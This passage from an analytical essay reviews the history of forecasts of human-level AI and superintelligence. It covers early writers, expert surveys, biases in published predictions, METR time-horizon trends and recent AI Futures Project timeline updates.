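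According to the same summary, he puts the growth of computing power for AI at about 240% a year. If that means an increase of 240%, the total multiplies by 3.4 each year and doubles about every seven months. In 1997 he assumed a doubling every 12 to 18 months, which is roughly half as fast. The two rates measure different things, however, because the 1997 figure was for the fastest single computer, whereas AI companies now add computing power by building many more data centres as well as by buying better chips.

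Bostrom has changed his mind less about whether people would choose to wait. In 1998 he accepted that political opposition might grow as machines neared human level, but thought that profit, curiosity and military rivalry would probably keep development going even without a guarantee of safety. In the 2026 interview he thought a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but doubted that competing companies and countries would agree to one.

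## How the early forecasts compare with one another and with those of AI researchers

Butler and Wiener warned about machines without saying when the machines would surpass people. Eight later writers, from Turing to Bostrom, gave dates. Not all eight wrote warnings, but those who did often relied on the others' figures.

| Writer | Year | What would arrive | Date | Years ahead | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
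|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A machine that passes for human in three of ten short conversations | About 2000 | 50 | Estimate of the storage needed | Expired |
| Turing | 1952 | A machine that passes with no questions barred | 2052 or later | At least 100 | None given | Open |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 | A guess | Expired |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that cause explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 | A guess | Expired |
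| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 | Brain anatomy and expected computer speeds | Expired |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 | The same, with the history of computers | Expired |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Roughly human problem-solving in chosen fields | 1995 to 2023 | 10 to 38 | Guess at when a general theory would arrive | Expired |
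| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists | 2036 | 51 | Computing prices and a model of research | Open |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | About 2010 | 22 | Brain-computation estimate | Expired |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | Hardware trends | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | The Singularity | 2021 | 25 | Brain-computation estimate | Expired |
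| Yudkowsky | 1997 | The Singularity | 2008 | 11 | Trend in other forecasts | Expired |
| Moravec | 1998 | Machines that match people at every skill | About 2048 | 50 | Brain-computation estimate and progress in robotics | Open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By about 2033 (later put below 50%) | 35 | Brain-computation estimate and progress in neuroscience | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | The Singularity | About 2008 | 7 | His own design for an AI | Expired |
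| Yudkowsky | 2002 | The Singularity | 2005 to 2020 | 3 to 18 | His own judgement | Expired |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 | 17 | Growth in computing power and data | Open |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Human-level AI | A fairly sizeable chance by about 2050 | 36 | Survey of experts | Open |

Eleven of these 18 forecasts have expired, and none came true on time. Machines met Turing's 1950 standard about 25 years late. They met Solomonoff's standard for human problem-solving a few years late, if mathematics and programming are enough to meet it. Of the seven forecasts still open, Turing's from 1952 may already have proved too cautious. If so, it is the only one in the table that set the date too late.

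### Better on hardware than on software

Most of these writers predicted hardware better than software. Home computers had the storage Turing wanted by 2000. Supercomputers reached Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain's computing power several years early, and Bostrom's higher figure within the range of dates he gave. In each case the software was not ready. The main exception is Good, whose forecast of computer speeds was about twenty years too early.

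Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguished goals that need "grind" from goals that need insight. Faster chips come mostly from grind, since thousands of engineers make small improvements that add up to a fairly steady trend. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. Anyone who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is assuming that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters often failed to defend this assumption.

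They cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example of such a forecast, which is a little unfair because Bostrom made a separate estimate for the software. His mistake was to expect neuroscience to provide the necessary insight by 2012.

Forecasters also get much less feedback about software. Someone who predicts next year's chip speeds soon finds out whether the method works, but Good had to wait 16 years to learn that his forecast of 1978 was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly see the results, neither of which is possible when predicting the first human-level AI.

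### Ranges and revisions

As the years passed, Good and Moravec moved their dates later. Within a year, Yudkowsky replaced his date with one 13 years earlier, and he eventually stopped giving dates. Vinge and Legg kept theirs, which makes their forecasts easier to test because they can be checked once those dates pass.

Some early writers gave a range of dates, but these ranges were narrow compared with the disagreement among forecasters. Good's 1959 range covered 17 years, and Legg's covered 32, from a 10% chance by 2018 to a 90% chance by 2050. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found a standard deviation of 26 years in a collection of published forecasts, even after leaving out dates beyond 2100. If those forecasts followed a bell curve, the middle 80% would span about 67 years, roughly twice Legg's range.

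### Simon and Minsky

Good's early dates look less eccentric beside what leading AI researchers were predicting. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, Herbert Simon said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, but in the same talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction was thirty years too early, as Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

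Simon's 1960 forecast, that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, is harder to interpret. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if machines were better at everything, people could keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest. Simon himself wrote that machines would be able to do any work "technologically", and that people would keep some of it for economic reasons. Taken literally, that is close to a forecast of human-level AI by 1980.

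In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. By 1967 he was more definite, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

Minsky was also far more optimistic than Good about hardware. At a 1961 panel discussion, he said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. Minsky was more confident that a 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

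Others in or near the field were more cautious. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners before machines could manage alone, and wrote that this might last 10 years or 500. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not discuss how soon human-level machines would come. Simon and Minsky may therefore have been more optimistic than most of their colleagues, who had less reason to publish their doubts.

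Technical expertise didn't guarantee a better forecast. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time, because the organisers had experience with computers and had broken the problem into sensible parts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, was much closer to the truth in 1965, when he predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, including the ambiguity of language.

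### "Three to eight years"

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach added that other researchers thought fifteen years more likely.

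According to histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a Stanford researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach wrote that he had watched Shakey hurry from office to office, but Raphael said nobody had demonstrated the robot for Darrach, because the laboratory was changing computers during his visit.

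Some of Darrach's errors are easy to check. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months and lay planks across crevices, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Most of the testimony against Darrach comes from people his article had embarrassed, and Muehlhauser did not have a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Minsky's later account of his views is also uncertain, because he recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of his saying so is from 1981. Even so, Darrach got so much else wrong that his word alone is not good enough evidence for the quotation. Minsky's own writing from 1967 is a better example of his optimism.

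### The 1972 survey

The first known survey of experts gives a more cautious picture. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, published it in *Nature*. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence:

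| Time from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found from archives that he did. Michie tried out the questionnaire that June at a small conference on Lake Como about the social effects of machine intelligence, then sent it to the 67 scientists. He had also chosen Good's 1965 paper as one of the conference readings.

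Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 answers to the question about human-level machines and put the median at fifty years, or 2022. She concluded that researchers had not simply kept saying "twenty years" since Dartmouth. The median is rough because the questionnaire seems to have had no option between twenty and fifty years. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. By either estimate, the typical respondent expected human-level AI at least twenty years after 1994, Good's central date for an ultraintelligent machine.

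The 27% who expected success within twenty years had turned out to be wrong by 1992. The next 32% had too by the end of 2022, because no machine could do the full range of human intellectual work. The remaining 42% could still be right.

The scientists' views were closer to Good's on the danger than on the date. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie thought nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

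### Ninety-five forecasts

Muehlhauser knew of no other survey about human-level AI until 2005, so the main evidence for the years between is what individuals chose to publish. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected such statements for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

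Armstrong and Sotala analysed these 95 forecasts. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the middle of the range if a forecaster gave one, and the 50% year if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance. He left dates for superintelligence and for AI slightly below human level unchanged, reasoning that there were few of either and about the same number of each.

This method requires some guesswork. Good's 1965 phrase "within the twentieth century" could be read as a deadline of 2000, 35 years ahead, or as a range starting in 1965, whose midpoint is 1982, 17 years ahead.

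Forecasts of 16 to 25 years were the most common, with 34 of the 95. Armstrong and Sotala thought a forecaster might prefer such a date because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant to damage the forecaster's career if wrong. That is only one possible motive, and the cluster does not show that any forecaster had it.

They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They estimated life expectancy for the people behind 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of those forecasts (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes a stronger test. The law implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

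### The finding about experts

The paper's best-known result was that experts and amateurs made almost identical forecasts. About 34% of the 62 "expert" forecasts and 39% of the 33 others put AI 16 to 25 years away. But Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison depended on a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached the forecast, and one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who used a model instead of intuition could therefore count as an amateur. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert.

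Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by what the forecasters did.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts differ considerably. People working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. AI Impacts found a similar gap in forecasts made since 2000, with a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Most early risk writers were closer to the AGI researchers and futurists, so it is not surprising that they gave earlier dates than the wider field.

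Sotala (2016), in his post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the mistake but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI dates badly, because they disagree widely, many of their past forecasts have failed, and people rarely develop skill at this kind of task. These are good reasons to distrust any single expert's date, but they do not show that experts are no better than amateurs, which was the claim he and Armstrong had to withdraw. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated that claim in their 2014 paper. MIRI added a warning to the 2012 paper in October 2017, according to its *Revisions* page.

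Armstrong and Sotala made another comparison that was misleading for a different reason. They found that 15 failed forecasts looked much like the whole collection, and suggested that recent forecasters might be making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts have. The failed forecasts are shorter on average than the whole set, even though people made the same mix of forecasts each time. The early writers' forecasts have the same bias, with a median of 22 years ahead for those that have expired and 36 for those still open.

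### Testing Platt's law

Platt's law is the quip that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away. For the law to hold, the predicted wait must be about thirty years and stay that long in later forecasts.

The early writers fit the first condition only loosely. Their 18 forecasts have a median of 24 years ahead, using the midpoint of each range. Good and Yudkowsky account for four forecasts each, but they do not distort the median, which is also 24 if only each writer's first forecast in the table is counted. However, the forecasts run from 7 years to at least 100, and only three of the 18 are between 25 and 35 years.

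Good's forecasts come closest to meeting the second condition, because his central estimate of the wait was 20 years in 1959 and 24 in 1970. Moravec pushed his date back 38 years in a decade, although his later target was more demanding. Vinge and Legg kept their dates as the wait grew shorter, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

The larger collection seems to fit Platt's claim better. AI Impacts found a median wait of thirty years and a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a forecast and the length of the wait. However, most of those forecasts were made within a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show whether the wait stays constant over the long run. The six forecasts made before 1980 all gave waits of less than thirty years. If early and late forecasters had the same outlook, each forecast would have a one-half chance of falling below the median, so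 all six would do so only 1.6% of the time.

Surveys of experts are also evidence against the law. The median predicted wait was between 42 and 50 years in 1972 and about 27 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. It was 24 years in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about a harder milestone than either of the others. The respondents were different kinds of people in each survey, so the exact size of the fall is not very informative, but the predicted wait has not stayed at thirty years.

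A rational forecaster expecting an unpredictable discovery would predict the same wait every year, so a constant wait would not prove that forecasters were ignoring the evidence.

### Who gets into the collection

The published forecasts are not a fair sample of what informed people believed. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of them and found that about 70% came from three sources:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists.
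- 18 came from the circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.
- 23 came from people whom Alexander Kruel, a blogger interested in AI risk, interviewed in 2011 and 2012, including Legg.

He lists another 29 as "other", which would make 75 in total. He probably meant 19, since that gives the right total of 65 and makes the three sources 71% of it.

The searchers also missed relevant forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the collection had only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, so it omitted Solomonoff's 1985 paper. Armstrong (2012) reported in *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the original data, that nobody before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. But Turing had predicted one in 1952, as had 42% of the scientists Michie surveyed. Armstrong also noted that many early sceptics called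 AI impossible and so gave no date for him to record.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts that one person had made within ten years of each other from the original 95 entries. The last rule would count Yudkowsky's four forecasts from 1996 to 2002 as one. AI Impacts also added a few entries, which brought the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's estimated dates stayed at 2030, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

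Even a cleaned set of published forecasts leaves out people who never published one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to expect early dates to be published more often, such as people's tendency to state beliefs they think others don't share. Comparisons of public statements with surveys of similar people suggest that this bias makes the median published forecast less than ten years too early. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out that people who expect AI soon are also more likely to make a career of it. That could partly explain why AGI researchers give earlier dates than everyone else, although they may also know something that others do not.

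Surveys avoid some of these problems if they reach the right people. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, noted that many surveys after Michie's mostly questioned people outside AI or enthusiasts for human-level AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues instead approached researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and checked whether some groups were more likely to reply than others.

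Early risk writers were an even more self-selected group. Someone who thinks superintelligence is many centuries away has little reason to spend years warning about it, so those who did probably expected it sooner than most of their contemporaries. Turing was an exception, since he discussed the danger on the radio even though he thought it might be nearly a thousand years away.

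## Whether past errors count against short forecasts today

People have been forecasting human-level AI for more than sixty years, and every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Some of the forecasters were among the best researchers of their time, and several were confident. Anyone who now expects superintelligence within a few years is in much the same position, so it is unclear why the new date should be trusted more than the old ones.

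Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts partly because he kept meeting this argument. One public website makes it by listing about twenty AI predictions whose dates have passed and explaining why each was wrong. They range from Simon's chess forecast to Elon Musk's claim in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person within a year. The list includes no successful predictions, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. It also includes the remark that Minsky denied making, and it counts Vinge as wrong since 2023, although his window runs to the end of 2030. Some entries are about driverless cars and radiologists, but a person can misjudge how fast hospitals will adopt software without misjudging how capable the software will become.

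The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history more carefully in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe progress towards general-purpose machines as a ladder on which nobody can see how many rungs are left. The builders of the first programmable computers thought they were near the top, and the Dartmouth organisers hoped to get much further in one summer, but many steps remained. Researchers who now say that only larger models or better learning methods are missing may be making the same mistake. The essay's main argument, however, is about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations must first rearrange their work around it, as factories did for electric motors. They could be right about this even if short forecasts of AI capabilities are also right.

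Hubert Dreyfus made the best early case for scepticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for RAND. He pointed to missed deadlines and gave a reason to expect more. The programs of the time followed explicit rules, and Dreyfus thought people manage chess and language largely without them. A good player notices that one part of the board looks promising before calculating moves, and a listener picks the sensible meaning of an ambiguous sentence without checking the others. If he was right, success on simple problems would not carry over to hard ones.

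Muehlhauser expected a poor critique but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus caused some of the confusion himself by often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with 1960s methods.

That qualification matters now because language models do not run on hand-written rules and cope well with ambiguity. At a 1961 panel that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a simple job. Neural networks fit that description fairly well. To repeat Dreyfus's success today, a critic would need to explain what current methods cannot do, as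 Dreyfus did for the methods of his time, rather than just list old errors.

### How much sixty years of failure proves

Past forecasts also varied more than the sceptical argument implies. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973 and found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect afterwards. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take five to 500 years.

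The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly in expert systems. One of these, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could end badly.

The failures are not independent either. Someone who wrongly predicts twenty football matches is probably bad at predicting football, but twenty wrong forecasts of a single event may show only that the event is taking longer than expected, because the same delay makes them all wrong.

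A simple example shows how much the long wait should count. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 35 years, which is close to Good's forecast, and thought the chance was the same every year. If p is the yearly chance, then

(1 − p)³⁵ = 0.5

and p is about 2%. If nothing happens in the first year, the forecaster still has a 2% chance for the next year and a 50% chance for the next 35. The date therefore moves back a year for every year that passes.

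| Year of forecast | Date by which the chance reaches 50% | Chance, as seen in 1965, of waiting this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2000 | 100% |
| 1985 | 2020 | 67% |
| 2000 | 2035 | 50% |
| 2026 | 2061 | 30% |

This forecaster would have sounded foolish for decades without making a mistake, and a wait of 61 years would not have been very surprising.

The long wait is strong evidence against a confident forecast but only weak evidence against a 50% one. A 90% chance within 35 years, spread evenly in the same way, implies a chance of less than 2% that the wait would last 61 years. A sceptic's 10% chance within 35 years implies an 83% chance of so long a wait. The wait therefore favours the sceptic over the 50% forecaster by a little under 3 to 1, and the 50% forecaster over the confident one by more than 16 to 1.

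Without other evidence, forecasters who are unsure of the yearly chance of superintelligence should also slowly lower their estimate as the years pass and it doesn't arrive. Someone in 1965 who thought the 50% forecaster and the sceptic equally likely to be right would have put the chance of superintelligence within 35 years at 30%. By 2026, after 61 years without it, that person's estimate for the next 35 years would have fallen to about 21%. Anyone with a short forecast today therefore needs a reason to think the yearly chance has risen.

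The example excuses only people who were waiting for an unpredictable discovery. Good and Moravec argued partly from trends in hardware, and if a trend is steady, the predicted date should get closer as the years pass. If forecasters keep having to move the date later, they have probably left something out.

### Bostrom's reply about hardware

In his 1998 paper Bostrom argued that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s was poor evidence about later decades because he, like Moravec, blamed it on weak hardware, and that problem was about to disappear. Even by his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, researchers' computers had been a hundred million times too slow, so AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded at that stage", however good the programmers were. He took the stagnation to show that AI was harder than some pioneers had thought, but not that it would never work.

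If weak hardware had been the only cause, AI should have advanced rapidly once supercomputers passed that lower estimate in 2005, and it didn't. But a narrower version of his reply has held up. Backpropagation's poor results on small computers were a bad guide to what it could do on large ones.

The reply is less useful for choosing a date, because forecasters in any decade can say that the missing ingredient has just arrived or soon will, and they can't all be right.

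### Planning for an early date

Another reply is to accept that the dates are unreliable and consider what people should do about it. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, Turchin argues that safety planners pay too much attention to the median. Someone responsible for a bridge wants to know how soon it might collapse, and the date by which it has a 50% chance of collapsing is of little use to them. If safety researchers aim to be ready by the median date, there is about a 50% chance that dangerous AI will arrive before they are ready.

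Turchin suggests planning for the date by which the chance of dangerous AI reaches 5%. From a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, he derived a chance of about 1.25% a year, which adds up to 5% in four years. Those four years passed without such an AI, which was 95% likely by his estimate.

Oddly, if the yearly chance is constant, the 5% date in his rule never gets closer. At 2% a year, it is always about two and a half years away. A government therefore can't use the rule to decide when to start preparing. The rule implies that preparations should already be in place and should stay in place. Preparation also has drawbacks, and Turchin himself warns that rushed action could get in the way of slower work that would do more good.

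Even so, his argument means the sceptic has more to prove. A sceptic can easily doubt that superintelligence will arrive by 2028, but dismissing the risk requires confidence that the chance is tiny, which a list of failed forecasts cannot justify. Even the sceptic in the example above, who gives a 10% chance over 35 years, must give about 3% over the next ten, and many people would insure against a 3% chance of catastrophe.

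### What forecasters can measure now

Good had neuron counts, component speeds and a few impressive programs, but no measurement of how machines' capabilities changed from year to year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now publishes one. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then calculates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

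Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, horizons would reach about 2,000 hours, or one working year, in autumn 2028, after a little over six more doublings. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

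Errors in the horizons would not change that date much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time matters more. It changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but it depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

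More importantly, the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and precisely specified, so a two-hour task would take two hours for a freelancer or a new employee with little background. Someone who knew the project well might be much faster. Most jobs also depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

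Models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a likely reason. The speed-up it found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts because a computer can check the answers.

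In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. That gap need not rule out short forecasts, because it amounts to only about five doublings. If horizons on real work were growing as fast as METR's, they would be about a year and a half behind.

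Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which is more damaging to short forecasts. If that continued, the gap between the actual and extrapolated horizons would keep widening. But four months is too short to establish a trend, so forecasters on both sides should want to see the next year of figures.

AI's recent mathematical proofs are a different kind of evidence, since a correct proof needs no extrapolation. The theorem-proving programs that impressed Good mostly proved known results, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof settled an open question. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay against AI companies' hype, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the mathematical breakthroughs those companies had advertised were less novel than they looked, but that objection has little force against the solution of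 an open problem.

A better reason for caution is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its problems are exact and a computer can often check the proofs. A model that can prove theorems may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research programme. Proving theorems, like playing chess, may require less general intelligence than people assumed.

Today's forecasters have much better evidence than Good had that machines are improving quickly at difficult intellectual work. Like him, they still have to guess how much improvement is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had estimated that an AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time to replace a company's programmers. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he lowered that to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At METR's latest estimate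 of how fast task lengths are growing, this change brings the date forward by less than six months. The larger risk is that an AI could complete self-contained tasks of any length and still be unable to replace the programmers.

### How the forecasts have moved

In surveys by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' forecasts shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, but in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, it was 2047. The date for automating every occupation also moved, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 answers are now three years old, so 2047 is not a reliable guide to what researchers think today.

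The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes how AI might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Many readers wrongly thought the team was confident of 2027.

Several newspapers compared the team's later medians with the year it had earlier considered most likely, and reported a long delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this and gives the history of its median forecasts for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

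| When they gave the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The two forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and only three years apart by April 2025. Nearly all of the change was in Lifland's forecast. He had started by assuming that people working on AI safety lean towards short forecasts. He revised his date several times when models did better than he expected.

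The team has also checked the scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's full automation of coding would come in late 2027 and its superintelligence in mid-2029. By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. It also reported some missed predictions, including one that China would by then have merged its main AI projects.

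The forecasts then moved sharply earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected AI soonest, had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

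Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Such a surprising result could mean that progress is much faster than they had thought, or that the estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argued for very fast progress, but she relied on the same assessment, so her post is not independent support.

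Unlike Good, whose revisions pushed his central date later, Kokotajlo has moved his dates earlier, then later, then earlier again. Revisions in both directions are what one would expect from people responding to evidence, since a forecaster who can tell that the next revision will be later should make it now. But a change of two or three years within ten months, largely because of one report, also shows that no single date should be given much weight.

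The team forecast that AI would likely be able to replace a company's AI researchers by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They will know whether this happened less than fourteen months after making the forecast.

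## How soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI could replace a company's researchers because it expects progress to speed up sharply after that. Most of the early writers also thought superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Turing said machines would outstrip people soon after they began to think, Yudkowsky calculated a transition of four years in 1996, and Vinge considered one of less than 100 hours. In Solomonoff's worked example, about six years pass between machines matching the computer science community and the infinity point.

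### What the argument assumes

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument needs five assumptions, and people have questioned all of them:

- Someone builds a machine that can do AI research about as well as the people who built it.
- A machine that is better at this research can design a successor that is better still.
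- Improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.
- Chips, electricity, experiments and everything else the research needs can keep up.
- The people in charge let the process continue.

The date of superintelligence depends partly on when someone builds the AI researcher. The other four assumptions determine how long superintelligence would take after that, and they could hold whether the AI researcher arrives in 2028 or 2128.

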